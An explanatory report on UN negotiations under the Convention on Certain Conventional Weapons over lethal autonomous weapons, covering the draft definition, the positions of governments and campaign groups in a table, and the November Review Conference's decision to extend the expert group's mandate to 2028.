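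The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target. This definition depends on what a weapon does. It has no size limit, and it can cover a single weapon or a group. Some details changed before the final version. In the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations got important paragraphs removed at the last minute. In the same transcript, the group's chair lists the main subjects of the agreed text as the definition, international law, human control, reducing risks and accountability, and doesn't mention limits on size or number.

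The group's earlier report, from 2023, comes closer to limiting the number of machines. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it includes limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation. A government could limit the scope by capping how many machines take part, but the cap would apply equally to quadcopters and bombers.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should happen next. The governments' positions in the table below come mainly from United Nations transcripts, one of which records Turkey's reservations about the text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two of the proposed timetables, and Human Rights Watch (2026) sets out the campaigners' demand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published its own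 proposals in August. The Turkish news channel Anews reports the American position.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | A binding treaty by the end of 2026 |
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots | One year to negotiate a binding protocol |
| Seven countries from different regions | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028 |
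| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol, based on the agreed text |
| ICRC | A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and limits on others |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that kept the consensus |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone |
| Turkey | No use of the text as a step towards a further instrument |
| Russia | More discussion, but no new restrictions |
| United States | No immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

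The convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal that most countries support. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others accepted "develop". The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

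The result is similar to the Peruvian timetable but does not promise a draft protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules and got most of what they wanted, because the mandate does not commit them to a treaty.

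A majority of countries wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could start negotiating there instead. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions had earlier left the consensus process and written their own treaty, but several of the largest military powers did not join it.
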